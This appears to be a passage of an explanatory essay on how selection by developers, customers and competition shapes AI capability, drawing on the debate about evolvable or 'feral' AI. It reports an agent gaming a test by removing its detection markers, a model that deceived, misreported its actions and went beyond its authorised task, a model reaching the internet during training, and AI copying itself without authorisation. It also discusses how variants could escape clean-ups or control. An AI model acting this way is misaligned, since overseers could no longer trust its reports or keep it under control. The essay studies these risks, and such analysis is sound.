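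Selection can also improve a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Lo and Zhao mention a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine project that got a perfect score on an automatic test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. Replacing human judges with automatic scoring therefore does not prevent cheating. One precaution is to hide the final test. The AIDE² system keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation.

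Whether selecting for one trait brings wider benefits therefore depends largely on which other traits correlate with it. Skill at one set of coding problems usually correlates with skill at others, so selecting for it can make a system more capable in general. Selecting for low token use made systems less capable because low token use was correlated with poor arithmetic. Engineers can estimate these correlations before selection begins by measuring several abilities across many variants, though strong selection may lead to unusual variants in which the correlations don't hold.

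It also matters whether AI systems continue to be copied because they are useful to people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), models AI lineages that can either help people or put all their resources into copying themselves. Copies that share hardware and code can all fail at once, and people may choose which ones to restore.

Suppose a selfish lineage grows 1.3-fold in a normal year and a helpful one 1.2-fold, and a shared failure hits both every tenth year. If people restore 80% of the helpful lineage but only 20% of the selfish one, the helpful lineage grows about fourfold over the decade and the selfish one about twofold. If people restore half of each, the selfish lineage grows about fivefold and the helpful one less than threefold. Helping people gives a lineage an advantage only if people can tell which systems helped them,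 and only while those systems need people to restore them.

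## What deployed AI shows about selection for capability

People also decide at several points whether the AI systems they use every day survive. A developer trains a model, tests it and chooses whether to release it. Customers then pick among the models on sale, and the developer eventually withdraws some of them. Different traits help a model survive at different points.

| Point of selection | What helps a model through | Who decides |
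|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting text, then scoring well on set tasks | Researchers, who write the objective |
| Internal tests | Ability, honesty, staying within permitted limits | The developer's testing staff |
| Release | Enough improvement to sell, at an acceptable risk | The developer's managers |
| Customers' choice | Usefulness for the customer's own work | Customers, or software they set up |
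| Price | Adequate results for little money | The developer sets it and customers respond |
| Retirement | Income and loyalty compared with running costs | The developer |

### What training rewards

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers measure its errors as

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives it 1/3 has a loss of about 1.10. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving science problems, writing code and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both stages adjust one network instead of choosing among copies. The choice among variants comes when researchers decide which training methods to reuse in the next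 model.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the losses of Anthropic's models and some objections, including that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

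| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below o1 and o3, which had more training in solving problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that text-prediction loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from training after pretraining. For most of that time, capability rose because developers rewarded it directly, and better prediction contributed little. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

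### Tests and the release decision

High capability can delay a model's release. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend and can block the model before staff start using it.

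GPT-6 Astra passed and went on sale, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model, which was due in October. The model had improved in some ways and gave up less readily when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that work on safety and alignment always involves a trade-off.

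A model that keeps going when a task gets hard may also be more likely to overstep its limits. If the two traits are correlated, selecting for persistence would also increase overreach. One model is too little evidence to establish the link, but it is a good reason to measure both traits together. The decision also removed only one variant, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable than anything the company had sold before.

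A developer can also keep using a model it never sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Anyone who studied only the models on sale would therefore have underestimated how far selection had raised capability.

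AI systems now do part of the work of developing new AI systems. Since August, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). People still choose the goals and approve releases. But if models come to lead most of the research, people's control over which designs get copied will depend on how well they can check work they did not do.

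### How fast capability has risen

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, in March 2026. Humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The 30-point difference came from the software around the model. Changing only the prompt also greatly changed the arithmetic of Pilgrim's market agents.

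Mathematics shows a similar jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best model scored about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Task length doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and apparently every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the last doubling time would be about eight months, so these figures alone cannot establish that progress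 sped up.

There is better evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. METR later examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes the conclusion hard for others to check.

Kaplan writes that most of this rise in recent years came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability out of the same computation, rather than from more computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated this figure. Computing power is still essential, partly because researchers need it to discover better methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,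 expects progress to speed up as AI does more of that research, even if training runs do not grow much (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

Algorithmic progress postpones the point at which more capability stops being worthwhile. In the toy contest between two animals, each could sustain 16 units of intelligence when a unit used up 0.3 and average winnings were 5. If a unit used up 0.15, each could sustain 33. Animals can evolve more efficient neurons, but only through chance mutations. Engineers can look for efficiency deliberately, and a company can use a new method in its next model without waiting for it to spread through a population.

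Deployed AI systems have become more capable because people aim for capability and pay for it. They are committing more money to this than anyone has spent to make an animal lineage more intelligent. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year in late November, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Four of its contracts for computing power total about $710 billion over several years, or about 14 years of income at that rate.

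The money could also run short. According to the same report, OpenAI's income was almost level with September's and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm the figures and said that its income from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. A shortfall could slow the development of new models, though it would not make existing ones less capable.

### Cheaper models and old favourites

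Customers pay for results on their own work, and a weaker model is often good enough. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models on 22 September 2026. Anthropic also sells Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are less capable than Fable 5.2. When it released Fable 5.2, it recommended Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks.

Some customers let software choose which AI model to use. HeadTopics' *Artificial AnalysisがAIモデル選定と一元管理システムTokedexを公開* describes Tokedex, a free system from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A customer can tell it, for example, to use the cheapest model that scores at least 50 on the company's intelligence index.

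When customers choose the cheapest model that meets a threshold, capability matters only up to that threshold. Suppose three models score 52, 65 and 80 and cost $1, $4 and $15 for the same work. With a threshold of 50, the first model gets all the work. Its developer gains nothing from these customers by raising its score to 60, but could lose all of them to a rival model that scores 50 and costs 90 cents. If the customers take on harder work and raise the threshold to 60, the second model gets all the work. Pressure to increase capability then depends on how quickly people find harder work for AI to do.

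These offers, recommendations and settings show that there is a market for weaker models, but not how much of the world's work those models do. The continued sale of cheap models is also poor evidence that their capability has stopped rising, because a cheap model on sale in late 2026 may be far more capable than the best model of 2023.

A model can also stay in use because people like it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained, many because they missed its manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Developers have less control over whether a model stays in use once they have published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because anyone with a copy can keep running it as long as suitable hardware exists.

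### Computer worms

Cheap models persist because people choose to run them, while computer worms persist even though almost everyone wants to get rid of them. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Whether it spreads depends on

new infections per infected machine = rate of spread × time before removal

Infections increase if each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before the worm is removed. A worm can therefore keep spreading even if each infected machine infects only one new machine every ten months, as long as the average machine stays infected for a year. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and was still on some machines more than a decade later, largely because their owners had never updated them.

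A computer worm needs very little intelligence to survive. It can repeat one fixed procedure for years without learning, as long as there are enough neglected machines to infect. Like the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes, it depends on copying machinery that others supply. It persists even though it isn't useful to anyone who runs it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry sees worms and viruses as a natural experiment in self-copying software that has run since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to attack but have never come close to taking over the internet, because defenders kept adapting. This is reassuring about simple programs but much less so about programs that evolve, because most computer viruses copy themselves without mutation or recombination, as Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*. Some viruses do alter their own code, but people write the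 new strains, so decades of worms have hardly tested what natural selection would do to self-copying software.

### Competition or domestication

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection can act on AI systems before they copy themselves, because competition between companies and between countries already meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ, developers carry features over from one system to the next, and the more successful designs spread. Companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, and the record since 2023 fits this part of the argument well.

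Hendrycks argues, more controversially, that selection will favour selfish AI, which spreads at people's expense. Suppose two companies use agents that differ in only one rule. The first agent must never break the law, and the second must not get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options plus a few profitable illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks argues that careful developers could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

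Events at OpenAI show that competition can penalise caution without eliminating it, at least at a company with a large lead over most rivals. On 20 September 2026, a fault in the network filters allowed one of its models to connect to the internet during training. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the incident. It later acknowledged that the pause had made it less competitive.

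Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication instead. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think those conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which rates how Darwinian a process is along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian processes, changes are small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody foresees which changes will help. AI companies redesign systems in large jumps, borrow from rivals and choose changes for a reason. Selection therefore depends on people's preferences, and people mostly want AI that is obedient and harmless. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

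The domestication analogy fits the present market better than Hendrycks's does, because people control which commercial models get copied. But breeders can unintentionally change traits correlated with the ones they select for, as pig farmers may have done with brain size.

### The argument over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels continued the dispute in a PNAS paper. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They contrast breeder selection with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, as with the parasites in Tierra. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major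 transition in evolution* reproduces the paper's abstract.

A paper that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that breeding isn't safe either. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which have little effect on whether a farmer can control a cow. Developers will probably select AI for growing cognitive capacity, and people keep control because they have more of that capacity. The paper describes this selection as "closing the very gap that enables human control."

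Müller and colleagues also hold that AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no brain. This kind of danger depends on whether a system can copy itself, vary and use resources that people need.

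They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute, because partial control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies of a program but only 90% of a resistant variant, and the survivors multiply back to the original total after each round. Each round then makes the variant ten times as common relative to the ordinary copies. If it starts as one copy in a million, it makes up half the population after six rounds. The calculation assumes that a resistant variant already exists, and a program that copies itself perfectly would never produce one.

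Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, and in a PNAS letter that July. Boudry agrees that self-copying AI agents in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing them, but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close we are to that. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which they cite as a step towards an ecosystem, still depends on coding tests that people chose. Many users with different aims are still breeders, just as thousands of farmers bred dogs and crops without coordinating their choices.

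Boudry's best-known counterexample to the claim about cognitive capacity is the chess computer. For decades people have selected chess programs for strength, and they now beat every human without having become harder to control. The example refutes the idea that any gain in ability brings a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use the internet, because even the strongest chess program can only choose moves.

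Direct evidence on whether more capable models are harder to control is mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic's largest recent model had a better automatic misalignment score than its smallest (2.67 versus 3.19, where lower is better). Kaplan cautions that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the lower scores harder to interpret.

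In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports them, since a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing a disastrous action that a model takes once in 100,000 tasks. If the model were released and performed ten million tasks a day, it would take that action about 100 times a day. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they think regulators should act before the evidence is complete.

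Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, as when countries gave up nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel. Boudry also points out that dog breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. But a breeder who missed a dangerous trait in a dog had only that dog and its puppies to deal with, whereas a developer who misses one in a model may have millions of copies running within a day.

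Boudry disagrees most sharply with Müller and colleagues about deception. Boudry argues that successful deception helps an animal spread its genes, whereas nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. The claim about language models is too strong, because deception can affect whether a model is deployed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its actions, and a model that hid the same behaviour better might have been released. Suppose 10% of candidate models are deceptive and tests catch 80% of those. About 2% of the models that pass will be deceptive. Testing therefore makes deception much rarer, but the remaining deceptive models are the ones the tests could not detect, and developers may build on them. Boudry is right that this process does not require a model to want anything, and Müller and colleagues are right that selection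 can still favour deception.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest making the dispute easier to test by checking for five properties: whether a system, along with the software around it, can copy itself without help; whether it can pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code; whether it generates variants; whether those variants face selection; and whether it can act on the outside world. A typical worm copies itself and acts on other machines but seldom varies. The Darwin Gödel Machine varies and faces selection, but its copies stay inside an experiment. A system with all five properties would be much closer to the ecosystem scenario than either, whatever its score on a reasoning test.

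### Predictions from pressure and from simple life

The rise in AI capability in 2026 is strong evidence that selection pressure works when people direct it at capability and have methods for improving it. It does not show that pressure must keep producing more capable AI. Customers who need only a fixed level of capability direct pressure at price instead. Developers also need tests that separate a good model from a better one, and fewer such tests remain as models improve. METR had trouble finding an upper limit for Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

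The people who apply the pressure can also reduce it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one (Infobae). If a new generation now takes six months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four. This would slow the rise in capability but not stop it, and it would work only if rivals waited too.

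The success of bacteria is a poor reason to expect AI to stay simple, because bacteria don't have to pass tests of intelligence to survive. If a laboratory kept only the bacteria that could solve mazes, the success of ordinary bacteria elsewhere would be little guide to what evolved there. Developers have been selecting AI models in a similar way, and scores on one standard test have risen from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

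Simple organisms are a better guide to what might happen if AI systems copied themselves without people's help. A program that needs scarce hardware would be at a disadvantage. Suppose a capable program can run on one machine in 100 and copies itself to half of those, while a simple program can run on any machine and copies itself to one in 20. Among 10,000 machines, the capable program ends up on 50 and the simple one on 500. Better algorithms could reverse the result by letting the capable program run on ordinary machines, so ecosystem selection could favour either. If it favoured the simple one, people would still have a problem, because a program can use up resources or do damage even if it can't reason.
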